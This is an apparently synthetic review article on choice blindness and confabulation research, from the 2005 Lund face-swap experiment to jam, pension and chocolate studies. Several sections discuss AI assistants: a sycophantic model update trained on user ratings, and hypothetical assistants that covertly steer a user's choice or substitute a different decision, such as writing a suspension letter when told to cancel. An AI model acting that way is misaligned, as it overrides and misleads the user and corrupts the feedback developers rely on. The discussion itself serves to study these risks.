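# Choice Blindness and Covert Steering by Conversational AI

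## What choice blindness is and why it matters for AI assistants

Choice blindness is people's failure to object when an outcome they did not choose is presented to them as their own choice. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden named the effect in 2005. Researchers have since looked for it in moral and political opinions and, most recently, in people's judgments of AI-written answers.

In the original task, an experimenter holds up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant points at the one he finds more attractive. The experimenter lays the pictures down, slides the chosen one across the table and asks the participant why he preferred it. On a few trials, the experimenter uses a second card hidden behind each photograph and a conjuror's move to swap the pictures, so the participant gets the one he rejected. He picks up the card and explains what he likes about a woman he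 turned down a few seconds earlier. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found that participants objected on the spot in only 13% of these trials. In their example of the most telling kind of answer, a person who picked a blond woman says he chose her for her dark hair.

Researchers dispute whether people fail to notice the swap or only fail to mention it. The word "blindness" suggests the first, but the definition above is meant to leave the question open.

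The name echoes change blindness, the tendency to miss a large change in a picture or scene when something briefly interrupts the view. Johansson and colleagues, who call their effect an extension of change blindness, added the person's own intention. Someone who misses a change in a street scene has failed to compare two images, but a person who accepts the wrong face has also failed to notice that it isn't the one he wanted, and he then defends it.

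Choice blindness differs from ordinary persuasion. A persuader uses arguments, pressure or flattery to change what people choose. In a swap trial, nobody argues for the other face, and the experimenter changes only what the participant receives after choosing.

A real change of mind can be hard to tell from an accepted swap, because people do not always notice their opinions changing. A person who changes his mind has formed a new judgment, while a person who accepts a swap has, at least at first, only a false belief about his old one. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own views, and their opinions moved toward the essays. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as the old one. The feeling of having wanted something all along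 is therefore weak evidence that one did. To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs a record of the person's answer from before anyone interfered with it.

### Confabulation

The explanations participants give matter as much as their failure to object. Psychologists use the word confabulation for giving reasons that one believes but that cannot be the real reasons for what one did. *Choice Blindness* (Johansson, 2006) describes a participant who cited earrings as his reason for choosing one woman, when only the woman he had rejected was wearing any.

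The idea that people do this routinely is older than the face experiment, and its best-known demonstration involves stockings. Nisbett and Wilson set up what looked like a consumer survey in a shop and asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People nevertheless favored the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Asked why, nobody mentioned position. Asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. (The finding was an accident. The researchers had been trying to influence shoppers with the smell of garments, and that did not work.)

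Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people say why they did something, they are mostly judging what would be a plausible cause, not remembering how they decided. Knit, sheerness and weave are plausible reasons for liking a stocking, but its place on a table is not. On this account, people will often be right about why they did something, but only when the true cause happens to be plausible.

Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on a job applicant in which the experimenters had varied five facts, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The readers rated the applicant and then said how much each fact had swayed them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would sway a person. If readers had private access to their own reasoning, they should have been more accurate than the guessers, but they weren't.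 For judgments of intelligence, both groups were very accurate, with correlations of .94 and .98 between what they said and the true effects. For how much readers liked the applicant, their reports were inaccurate, correlating with the true effects at −.31. The two groups agreed closely throughout.

This seems to me-too-neat a picture only if one forgets the caveats that Nisbett and Wilson attached to it.

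Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The researchers also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, goes further and argues that the stockings case is not evidence against introspection about deciding. On its account, position was a cause of the shoppers' deciding but not part of it, and introspection is not a way of finding causes.

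This is partly right. A shopper may have found the last pair of stockings sheerer and said so truthfully, without knowing that its place in the row made it seem so. The face swaps are harder to explain that way, because a participant who chose a blond woman cannot have chosen her for her dark hair. They also show the error in individual participants, whereas the stockings experiment shows only a pattern across a group. A defender of introspection can still reply that the participant is describing the face in his hand instead of looking back at his decision. That makes little practical difference, because a fluent and sincere explanation still doesn't prove that the speaker made the choice he is explaining.

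### Constructed preference

People may defend a face they just rejected because they had little preference to begin with. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) reviews two decades of evidence that people often form a preference when asked for it, rather than recalling one they already hold. He borrows an old joke about three baseball umpires, in which the first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the research on preferences mostly supports the third umpire's view.

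His central evidence comes from gambles, including a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players compared two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Players chose between two bets, a safer one and a long shot, each worth nine chips on average. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They picked the two bets about equally often, yet 87% of those who picked the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot, so the bet they preferred depended on whether they were choosing or pricing.

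Slovic's explanation is that people focus on different things depending on the question. A price is an amount of money, so people setting one start from the amount they could win and adjust downward, usually not far enough. People choosing between bets give more weight to the odds. When researchers replaced the cash prizes with things like movie passes and dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%, as this explanation predicts. Economists who set out to discredit the finding kept reproducing it. Two teams eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, which suggests that constructed preferences can become stable when people get practice and have something to lose.

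If people construct their preferences when asked for them, choice blindness would be less mysterious, but a swap trial does not show that they do. The participant pointed at a particular face, and he may have had a clear preference and forgotten it, or trusted the experimenter more than himself. Johansson and colleagues state that their experiment warrants no conclusions about mechanism.

### How assistants learn from people's judgments

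Choice blindness matters for AI assistants because developers use people's stated preferences to shape how assistants behave. Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text, and train it further on examples of good answers. In the next stage, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT, the model writes answers to prompts, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Some of those signals come from people. In the standard arrangement, a paid annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, which produces a preference label. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many such labels so that it can score new answers without a person reading each one. Sometimes a language model, called a model judge, compares the answers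 instead of an annotator. Users also contribute through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal based on those ratings to an update of GPT-4o. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of accuracy and good judgment. OpenAI's early assessment was that the user ratings had probably contributed, along with other changes.

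Companies still collect both kinds of data. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers, and Anthropic (2026) states on its Transparency Hub that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback or bug reports. OpenAI states in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, subject to opt-outs. These statements are broad, and feedback can enter training in many ways, so a thumbs-up does not necessarily become a reward.

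In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) connects this practice to choice blindness, arguing that the usual procedure assumes a preference does not depend on how one asks for it, so that a single judgment per pair of answers is enough. The casino players' preferences did depend on how they were asked, though in a different domain. A developer who asks only for comparisons would never discover such an inconsistency, because it shows up only when somebody asks in a second way.

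### Three routes to a stated preference

An assistant could affect what a user says he wants at different moments. Suppose a user is thinking about leaving his gym.

The assistant could influence the user's preference before he expresses it, for example by dwelling on the drawbacks of canceling or describing a temporary suspension more favorably, and the user then decides to suspend. This is steering if he had not set suspension as a target, since steering is influence that moves a user's choice or stated view toward a target he did not set. The decision is still his in the sense that he made it and would recognize it. Constructed preference makes this kind of influence effective, because a user who has not yet worked out what he wants has little to weigh against the assistant's framing.

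An assistant could also shape the wording of a user's view. Suppose a user types that he is probably done with the gym and asks for help putting it properly. The draft says he needs a break, and he finds this reasonable and adopts it. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) cites earlier research in which opinionated writing assistance shifted both the views in people's texts and their attitudes afterwards. Cases like the gym example are hard to judge because the user may not have had a definite view for the draft to change.

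The assistant could also replace the user's preference after he has stated it. For example, the user says "cancel," but the assistant writes a letter asking for a suspension, saves a note that he prefers to suspend, or opens its next reply with "since you've decided to suspend." This is called substitution, which means recording, restating or carrying out a different decision from the one the user stated. Yang distinguishes it from persuasion, which typically works before anyone acts on a decision, and proposes checking for it by asking whether the completed action implements the user's instruction. Checking only whether the task was completed would miss substitution, because a suspension letter sent on time would pass.

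Substitution is the route that most closely resembles choice blindness. In both cases a person makes a definite choice, receives something else as if it were that choice, and has a chance to object. The swap should be easier to notice in a chat, where the user's own words usually stay on the screen, than in the experiment, where the chosen photograph is hidden. But the experimenter makes the participant look at the substituted face and talk about it, while a user may only glance at a letter before sending it, which could make the swap easier to miss. An assistant can also substitute something for the user's choice unintentionally, by summarizing it carelessly.

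Users' confidence that they would notice a swap is not good evidence that they would. Johansson and colleagues described a hypothetical experiment involving such swaps to participants who had just missed every one, and 84% believed they would have noticed.

Choice blindness raises two questions for anyone who builds or oversees AI assistants. Can an assistant steer or replace what people say they want without their noticing? And can developers trust the labels and ratings that people give them for training? Evidence on one does not settle the other. Nobody swaps the answers in ordinary annotation, so the share of swaps that annotators miss in an experiment is not the share of labels that are wrong. But the questions are connected, because a user who accepts a substituted decision may also give it a thumbs-up, and a developer who trains on that rating would be rewarding the substitution.

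## The 2005 face experiment and how a swap test is run and scored

Johansson and colleagues told their 120 participants that the study was about choice and facial attractiveness. Each participant judged 15 pairs of grayscale photographs. The experimenters said beforehand that they would sometimes ask for the reasons behind a choice, but didn't say when. They asked on six of the pairs, and on three of those six they had just swapped the pictures.

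Johansson's thesis explains the trick, which the group developed with a professional magician. On a swap trial, the hidden card behind each photograph shows the other face of the pair. The front cards have black backs that match the table's black cover, so they are nearly invisible face down. When the experimenter lowers the pictures and slides the "chosen" one across, the hidden card moves and the front card stays on the table under his sleeve until he pulls it back into a compartment at the table's end. The picture is out of sight for about two seconds. Two participants noticed the trick because the experimenter performed it badly. The researchers excluded them, leaving 118 people and 354 swaps.

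The researchers varied viewing time and facial similarity between groups. Participants had two seconds, five seconds, or as long as they liked to look at each pair, and the two faces in the swapped pairs were either more or less alike. Fifteen other people had rated the similarity of the faces in each pair from 1 to 10, and the average was 5.7 for the more similar set and 3.4 for the less similar one.

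Participants objected on the spot to 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%. Even with unlimited time and the less similar faces, they objected to no more than 27%. People with unlimited time detected more swaps than people with a fixed time. Detection was not measurably better with five seconds than with two, or with the less similar faces than with the more similar ones.

The researchers take the result for similarity as a sign that the effect is robust, but they tested a narrow range. The two sets are 2.3 points apart on a ten-point scale, and the researchers roughly matched the photographs in every pair for pose, background and attractiveness. Matching for attractiveness matters most, because it probably left many participants with only a slight preference to lose track of.

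The effect does not depend on cards either. In earlier versions on a computer, participants moved a cursor to the picture they preferred, and the two pictures switched places while a brief flash of the screen hid the change. Twenty people choosing between abstract patterns detected 19% of the swaps. In a version with men's faces, participants detected only 37%, even though eye tracking confirmed that they looked at the pictures both while choosing and while explaining their choices.

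### What counts as a detection

The 13% covers concurrent detection only, meaning objections at the time of the swap. The researchers were generous about what they accepted as an objection. A participant did not have to say that the pictures had changed places, and any sign that something had gone wrong with the choice was enough. Afterwards they interviewed everyone, giving away a little more at each step:

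1. They asked what the participant thought of the experiment, then whether anything about it was odd, then whether anything was strange about the pictures.
2. If the participant had still shown no sign of detection, they described an experiment with secret swaps, as if it were hypothetical, and asked whether he would have noticed.
3. They revealed the swaps and asked whether he had noticed anything of the kind.
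4. Unless he said no, they let him go through the pictures he had received and pick out the ones he thought they had swapped.

A correct pick counted as a retrospective detection. If the participant also picked unswapped pictures by mistake, the researchers classed the correct picks as "possible" retrospective detections and still included them in the total, in case people had been reluctant to speak up. The detection rate for the 354 swaps therefore depends on which kinds of detection are included.

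| Criterion | Swaps detected |
|---|---|
| Objections at the time of the swap | 46 (13%) |
| Also detections that came out by the "anything odd" question | 47 (13%) |
| Also everything that came out later, including possible detections | No more than 26% |

The figure under the lenient criterion is double the strict one, and almost all of the increase comes from people who mentioned nothing until the questions became more pointed. The strict figure leaves out anyone who noticed a swap but didn't say so, while the lenient figure includes false detections. Some participants may have recognized a rejected face only while going through the pile, and others may have guessed. A person who picks one picture at random from 15, of which three were swapped, has a one in five chance of being right.

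Concurrent detection is the right measure of how often people will speak up. A claim that people fail to notice swaps should rest on the lenient criterion, because it is the least favorable to that claim. Even by that criterion, about three quarters of the swaps in this experiment went undetected.

Johansson and colleagues expected that participants would detect more swaps if asked after each choice, "Is this the one you picked?" They didn't ask because they wanted to know what people do when they have no reason to check. They had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if told to look for them. The 13% is therefore the detection rate among unsuspecting people and doesn't measure how many swaps people could detect if they were looking.

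### Discarding trials after a first detection

A participant who catches one swap starts looking for the next. The researchers therefore rescored their data without the trials that followed each person's first detection, and the detection rate fell significantly. In one of the computer versions, 22 people chose between women's faces in 30 trials, five of which included a swap. They detected 32% of the swaps, or 20% after the correction. Nine people detected none, so 13 of the 22, or 59%, detected at least one. A reader's idea of the experiment could therefore depend heavily on which of these percentages they see.

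The correction can also lower the detection rate too much. Suppose 100 people each go through three swaps, and each person has a 10% chance of catching a swap until they catch one, after which they catch all the rest. The uncorrected rate is about 19%, and the correction correctly brings it back to 10%. Now suppose instead that 30 of the 100 are observant and catch every swap, while the other 70 never catch any. The uncorrected rate of 30% is then accurate, but the correction removes 60 of the 90 detections and none of the misses, leaving 30 detections in 240 trials, or 12.5%.

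Real people probably both become suspicious and differ in how observant they are, so the true rate likely lies between the two figures. The rate on each participant's first swap avoids both problems, because nothing has alerted anyone yet and every participant counts equally. It is the best single figure to report, alongside the corrected and uncorrected rates.

### Designing a swap test

Three swaps in 15 trials is a sensible default. More swaps per person add less information than they seem to because they come from the same people, and they also raise the chance that somebody becomes suspicious. If 118 participants each see one swap, a detection rate of 13% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. A tester who wants a smaller margin should recruit more people.

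Johansson and colleagues placed their swaps at the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs, so participants first had six ordinary trials to get used to receiving what they chose. But the same pairs always came at the same positions. If participants had caught the last swap more often than the first, the researchers could not have told whether participants had grown suspicious or the swap in that pair was easier to notice. Shuffling the pairs among the three positions would solve this.

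The experimenter also needs to ask for reasons on ordinary trials. Otherwise the question would give the swap away, and there would be no genuine explanations to compare with those given after swaps. In the 2005 experiment, groups that saw swaps on the similar pairs explained their ordinary choices on the dissimilar pairs, and vice versa, so across the experiment both kinds of explanation covered the same photographs.

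If a participant also objects on ordinary trials to pictures he did choose, his objection to a swap is weak evidence that he noticed it. The researchers recorded such mistakes in the interview, and a tester should record them during the trials too.

The experimenter's behavior is harder to control. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, gave participants hints, before or during the swaps, about how competent the experimenter was. In three experiments, people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. They may have checked more carefully or felt freer to complain, but either way, a clumsy experimenter and a smooth one will get different detection rates from the same pictures. Using a fixed script and dividing the experimenters evenly among the conditions helps. Because the person performing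 the swaps knows when they happen, someone else should decide from recordings what counts as an objection. The test deceives people, so it should end as the 2005 experiment did, with a full explanation and a request for consent to use the data.

### Choice blindness blindness

When asked in the interview about a hypothetical swap, 84% of the participants who had not detected the real ones believed that they would notice it. In the computer versions, the figure was about 87%. Johansson and colleagues call this overconfidence "choice blindness blindness." Researchers had already found similar overconfidence about change blindness, where people also expect to see changes that they miss.

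The figure soon became part of a debate over whether participants had really missed the swaps. In a commentary on *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), James Moore and Patrick Haggard suggested that some participants might have suspected a mismatch and been unwilling to admit it to the experimenter. The Lund group replied that it would be very odd for participants to notice a swap, hide that they had noticed, and then say they would have noticed one.

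This reply is weaker than it looks, because a participant who had noticed the swap and kept quiet could truthfully say that he would notice one. He would have to lie only at the next step, when the experimenter revealed the trick and asked whether he had seen anything like it. People's reactions to being told are better evidence. Many were astonished, and some at first refused to believe it. By the time of the reply, the group had tested close to 500 people and reported the same surprise in many of them. However, the experimenter has to judge who is surprised, and these reactions cannot show that every silent participant had missed the swap.

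### What people say about a face they rejected

Johansson and colleagues expected people to laugh more, say "I don't know" more often, and show less feeling, detail and confidence when a swap led them to explain a choice they had not made. They gave the transcripts to raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap. Three raters looked for simple features such as laughter and verb tense, and three others scored emotionality, specificity and certainty from 1 to 5.

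The two kinds of explanation did not differ on any of these measures. Average scores were near the middle of the scale, at 3.5 for emotionality, 3.1 for specificity and 3.3 for certainty, so it is unlikely that the explanations matched only because participants were bored. The raters found that participants questioned their own motives for choosing a face more often after a swap, but they did so in only 5% of those explanations.

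The researchers also checked what each participant said against the two photographs, and placed the explanations given after undetected swaps on a rough scale from confabulated to truthful.

| Category | What puts an explanation there |
|---|---|
| Specific confabulation | It mentions something that only the face in the participant's hand has |
| Detailed confabulation | It is unusually detailed |
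| Emotional confabulation | It is unusually emotional |
| Simple and relational confabulation (two categories) | It is too general to belong to either face |
| Uncertainty | The participant sounds very unsure |
| Dynamic report | The participant reflects on his own choice |
| Original choice | It fits only the face he originally chose |

Only the categories at the two ends establish where an explanation came from, and the researchers used them only when all the raters agreed. An answer such as "she has a nice face" fits both women. The researchers have a good reason to call it confabulation, since the participant says it about a woman he turned down, but the answer alone doesn't prove it. Placing emotional answers closer to the confabulated end is also a judgment call, because a participant who speaks enthusiastically about the wrong face might still be feeling enthusiasm for the right one.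 The sorting cannot extend to ordinary trials, because the participant is holding the face he chose, so any feature he mentions fits both the face he sees and the one he chose.

The strangest explanations fit the original choice instead of the swapped photograph. One participant, while holding a photograph of a solemn woman, said they had picked her because she smiled. The participant had apparently remembered a real reason for the original choice but failed to check it against the picture.

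In 2006 Johansson and colleagues repeated the comparison with a new set of explanations, this time counting words. Eighty people chose one face from each pair of women's faces, with four seconds per pair, and detected 27.5% of the swaps. After removing the detected swaps and some spoiled recordings, the researchers had 228 explanations from trials without a swap and 163 from undetected swaps. Some participants simply answered the question, using about 20 words on average. The experimenter encouraged others to go on for up to a minute, and they averaged 97 words.

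The researchers compared the explanations on more than 30 measures, including hedges, pauses, pronouns, vocabulary and several signs that other researchers had linked to lying. They found two differences, both in the long answers. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words in genuine explanations and 7.8% after a swap, and positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. With so many comparisons, one or two are likely to look significant by chance, and neither difference remains significant after the standard correction for multiple comparisons. The same methods revealed more than twenty differences between men and women, so they were sensitive enough to detect some differences in speech.

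The researchers add that neither difference appeared in the explanations from 2005. This is weak evidence against them, because the 2005 explanations were short, and the short answers from 2006 did not show the differences either. People given a full minute to talk may have slightly fewer good things to say about a face they rejected. Testing this would require a second set of long answers.

### From explanations to self-knowledge

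The explanations people make up after a swap look similar to the ones they give for their real choices, so they may be making those up too. In 2005 the Lund group raised the possibility that confabulation is normal and that truthful reporting is "something that needs to be argued for."

Johansson connects this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people explain themselves much as they explain others, by working out which beliefs and desires would make sense of what they did. On this account a participant sees that he pointed at a card and is now holding it, concludes that he wanted it, and looks for a likely reason. Johansson also points out that the experiment was a fair test of introspection. Critics of Nisbett and Wilson could blame forgetting, because many participants in those studies explained themselves minutes or hours later. Johansson's participants knew they would have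 to give reasons and gave them within seconds.

The similar wording is only weak evidence of a shared process, though. Johansson and colleagues mention that software that tries to tell lies from true statements by their wording is right only about 60 to 65% of the time. Lying and speaking honestly are different processes, so very different processes can produce nearly the same words. The researchers also concede that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none.

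Another objection, from Antony (2014) in *Degraded conditions*, is that many of the best-known studies of decision making test introspection when people have no reason for their decision, and that confabulation in those cases does not cast doubt on introspection in others. This objection applies better to the identical stockings than to the faces, which did differ. But the swap degrades the conditions in a different way, because the experimenter asks the participant why he chose a face that he did not choose. Even someone with perfect access to his own reasons could not give a true answer unless he noticed the swap.

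A swap test does not directly show what happens when people explain ordinary choices. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* (2025) notes that surprisingly little research has directly tested people's awareness of how they make everyday choices that involve weighing several features, such as which movie to watch.

Moore and Haggard accept that people confabulate reasons, but they doubt that people are often wrong about what they did. They think a person usually knows that he acted, but gets confused or deceives himself about why. They also thought the choice of a face was too trivial to support a general conclusion, and asked for a test with moral decisions, which the group later carried out. The group replied that introspection about some forms of decision may sometimes be confabulatory, which was a more modest position than its 2005 suggestion, and that the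 swap method itself is neutral on the larger question.

Some philosophers think that participants may not be confabulating. In their view, a participant comes to prefer the face in his hand because he believes he chose it. When he praises her eyes, he is giving honest and accurate reasons for his new preference, and is wrong only in thinking that he had it all along. His preferences would be fickle, but he would still know what they were. Participants' later choices give this view some support. When they saw the same pair again, they were much more likely than one would expect to pick the face they had received. But that result does not show whether their preference changed while they were talking or later.

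This reading works well for a remark like "she has lovely eyes," but less well for a man who picked a blond woman and then said he chose her for her dark hair. That is a claim about his past choice, and it stays false even if he now likes dark hair.

In *Refining our Understanding of Choice Blindness*, Davies raises further problems for the philosopher Dominic Lopes's version, in which formulating or stating reasons distorts people's original attitudes. Davies finds this less plausible for moral views, because people have often thought about their reasons for them before anyone asks. He adds that the studies Lopes relies on do not show that stating reasons systematically distorts attitudes, and that a person with a new preference would still be confabulating on some definitions of the term. Neither view clearly explains what people do right when they catch the swap or give a reason that is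 true of their original choice.

Davies suggests looking at memory instead. According to an old view of confabulation, people invent explanations to fill gaps in what they remember. On this view, a participant who remembers what he liked about a face does not need to invent anything, while one who has forgotten borrows a reason from the picture in front of him. This would explain why the same experiment produces both kinds of answer, without making any general claim about introspection. But it does not explain the participant who praised the woman's smile. He seems to have remembered it perfectly well, and still did not notice that the woman in the photograph wasn't smiling, so forgetting cannot be the whole explanation. Vogel, in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, still says that very little is known about the mechanisms, whether people detect the swap or miss it.

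## How detection varies with the material, the person and the setting

Researchers have repeated the swap test with food, money, school furniture and numbers on a scale. The share of swaps that people catch ranges from about a tenth to more than four fifths, partly because of what the researchers swapped and partly because of how they counted detections.

### From faces to jam, pensions and chocolate

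*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) stayed close to the original design. In Singapore, 32 people used a computer to choose one face from each of 20 pairs of women's faces, and typed their reasons for half of the choices. The program swapped five faces per person. Participants objected at once to 27 of the 160 swaps, or 16.9%, compared with 13% in the 2005 experiment. Only two of the 32 caught the first swap, so the detection rate was about 6% when no earlier swap could have made people suspicious. Twelve people objected at least once, and seven of them missed a later swap.

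The Singapore participants also rated each face separately, about six minutes after choosing. They rated the face they had originally chosen above the rejected one by a smaller margin in swapped pairs than in pairs where they hadn't given reasons for their choice. When 25 of them rated the faces again, an average of 16 days later, the margins no longer differed between the two kinds of pairs.

Taste and smell give similar figures. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) set up a tasting stand in a Swedish supermarket, where 180 shoppers compared two jams and two teas. The jars had a lid at each end and a divider in the middle. On swap trials, an experimenter secretly turned each jar over while closing it, so the jar of the shopper's favorite now had the rejected product on top. The experimenters then asked him to sample his favorite again and explain his choice.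 Each shopper experienced one swap. Shoppers objected immediately to 14.4% of the jam swaps and 13.8% of the tea swaps. The total rises to about a third if it includes shoppers who said afterwards that they had noticed and those who only remarked that the second sample was stronger, weaker or sweeter. Those remarks are doubtful evidence, because a second spoonful of the same jam can also taste different.

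McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, wanted to test a more consequential decision. Their 98 participants in Ireland spent nearly five minutes each round dividing an imaginary pension contribution among three to six funds. About five seconds after participants submitted their choices, a screen displayed them, and in two of the five rounds the experimenter had replaced one fund. The first replacement resembled the original fund, and the second had a clearly different level of risk. The session ended as soon as a participant objected, so anyone who objected to the first replacement never saw the second. Participants detected 28.5% of the replacements, or 37.2% assuming that everyone who caught the first would also have caught the second.

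These participants explained their choices differently from people shown swapped faces. In 62% of the explanations after a missed replacement, they described the fund they had originally picked. One had chosen a bond fund, was shown a biotechnology fund in its place, and praised it for its European government bonds. Only 20% contained details that contradicted the original choice. Most of these people had apparently kept their preference but approved a different fund because they didn't read the screen closely.

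Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, altered numbers instead of exchanging objects. In their experiment, 88 people rated how sympathetic 20 women looked, on a scale from 1 to 10, and saw each face again two seconds later with the rating beside it. The program had moved three of those ratings by three points. Participants objected to 107 of the 264 altered ratings, or 40.5%. (The paper's abstract gives about 41% as the share that participants missed, but the counts in the results make it the share they caught.)

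The highest detection rate was found in a study of chocolate. Somerville and McGowan (2016), in *Can chocolate cure blindness?*, tested children aged 8 to 12 and found that only 10 to 20% failed to notice when they got a chocolate they had not chosen. Children of the same ages showed the usual choice blindness with faces, so age does not explain the result.

In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014) found very different detection rates in two groups of young people. Adolescents who chose between pictures of classroom chairs on a computer objected about 10% of the time. Younger children, who chose between plastic toys and told the experimenter directly if something was wrong, objected more than half the time.

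Even among faces, detection can vary with the expression. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, gave 60 Chinese students pairs of neutral faces and pairs of sad ones, matched for similarity. The students detected about half as many swaps among the sad faces as among the neutral ones. They also tended to mention fewer facial features when explaining their choices of sad faces, which may mean they had looked less closely. Happy faces made no difference.

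| Study | Material | Sample | What counted as detection | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Women's faces | 118 people | Objecting at once | 13% of swaps |
| Taya and colleagues | Women's faces | 32 people, Singapore | Objecting at once | 17% of swaps |
| Same experiment | Same | Same | Any report, or saying "yes, I was in the swapped group" when told of one | 81% of people |
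| Hall and colleagues | Jam, tea | 180 shoppers | Objecting at once | 14% of swaps |
| Same experiment | Same | Same | Also later reports and remarks on a changed taste or smell | 32–33% of swaps |
| Wang and colleagues | Neutral faces, sad faces | 60 students | At once, or picking out the pair afterwards | 34% and 18% of swaps |
| McLaughlin and Somerville | One fund in a pension portfolio | 98 adults | At once or in closing questions | 28.5–37.2% of swaps |
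| Sagana and colleagues | Own rating, moved three points | 88 people, mostly students | Objecting at once | 40.5% of alterations |
| Sauerland and colleagues | Pictures of classroom chairs | 87 adolescents | Objecting at once, in writing | 10% of people |
| Same paper | Toys | 117 children | Objecting at once, aloud | 51–63%, by age and question |
| Somerville and McGowan | Chocolates | Children aged 8–12 | Noticing the swap | 80–90% of children |

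The rates in the last column are not a sound basis for ranking materials, because the experiments measured detection differently. Some rates are the share of swaps detected, and others are the share of people who detected a swap. These two measures can differ widely within a single experiment, as the two rows for Singapore show. The pension experiment stopped at the first objection, while most of the others continued and let suspicion build up. Typing a complaint also takes more effort than saying one aloud, which may lower the rates in experiments where people typed their responses.

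There appears to be no meta-analysis of choice blindness that makes these results comparable. Every experiment in the table produced the effect, though the one with chocolate came close to failing. This is only weak evidence that the effect is reliable, since researchers who found nothing may not have published.

### When the action goes wrong

In the experiments above, participants point or press a key as they intended, and the outcome changes afterwards. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) separated the action from the outcome. Its 80 participants saw each of 38 pairs of faces for three seconds. Playing cards then covered the faces, and participants moved a cursor to the card hiding the face they preferred. A face appeared there, and they either picked a reason for their choice from a list or pressed a button labeled "I actually prefer the other face."

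The program exchanged the faces under the cards on some trials and dragged the cursor to the wrong card on others. Sometimes it did both, so the cursor ended up on the wrong card but the participant still saw the face they had wanted. The table gives the share of trials on which participants rejected the face they received.

| | Cursor went where the participant aimed | Program dragged the cursor away |
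|---|---|---|
| Preferred face appeared | 1.6% | 59% |
| Other face appeared | 23% | 73% |

Participants accepted 77% of ordinary swaps, but only 27% of wrong faces that they reached through a dragged cursor. They also rejected the face they wanted in 59% of the trials where the cursor had gone astray. The cursor error added at least 50 percentage points to the rejection rate, whether the face was right or wrong, while the wrong face added no more than about 21, with or without the cursor error. Participants who rejected a face they had wanted were very confident, and not measurably more or less so than those who rejected a face they hadn't wanted.

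Vogel and colleagues take this as evidence against the theory that people routinely compare what they get with what they intended. They suggest that participants may have used a shortcut, assuming that if the cursor went to the wrong place, the result could not be their choice. The data do not show whether they did. The shortcut would be sensible in ordinary life, where clicking on the wrong thing nearly always produces the wrong thing, but the experiment deliberately made it fail. The researchers also tested only faces, which people may compare less carefully than a bill or a contract.

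This result means that people who object during a swap test may not have recognized the swap itself. If the software stutters on swap trials, they may be objecting to the stutter. A tester can check for this by adding trials in which the software glitches but delivers the right outcome. Outside the laboratory, the greater worry is that people will miss a real swap. Someone who pressed the right button and saw nothing odd happen lacks the cue that these participants relied on most.

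### Confidence and similarity

Many of the experiments also tested for factors that make people more likely to catch a swap. Most were too small to find anything but a large effect, so "no significant effect" in this literature often means that the researchers could not tell whether there was one. If each person sees one swap, a researcher needs about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a detection rate of 15% from one of 25%. None of the experiments in the table comes near that size, although several gained some precision by showing each person more than one swap.

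Marchant and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, report that people who feel surer of a decision are more likely to detect a change to it, but other evidence is mixed. In the Singapore study, participants rated their certainty before any swap, and these ratings predicted detection only after a person had already caught one. That analysis covered 30 trials from 11 people. Among the shoppers, those who caught a jam swap had rated the two jams further apart than those who missed it, but the same was not true of tea.

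Confidence measured after a swap does not help identify people who missed it. Shoppers who missed a swap were as confident in their choice as shoppers who received what they chose, at about 8 on a ten-point scale. They also found the two samples just as easy to tell apart. An assessor who wants to use confidence as a warning has to ask about it before showing the outcome.

Shoppers detected significantly more swaps with the least similar pair of jams than with the most similar pair, and the same was true of teas. But even with cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, or mango tea and one that smelled of the aniseed drink Pernod, they objected at once to no more than a fifth of the swaps, and by the most generous count they detected fewer than half.

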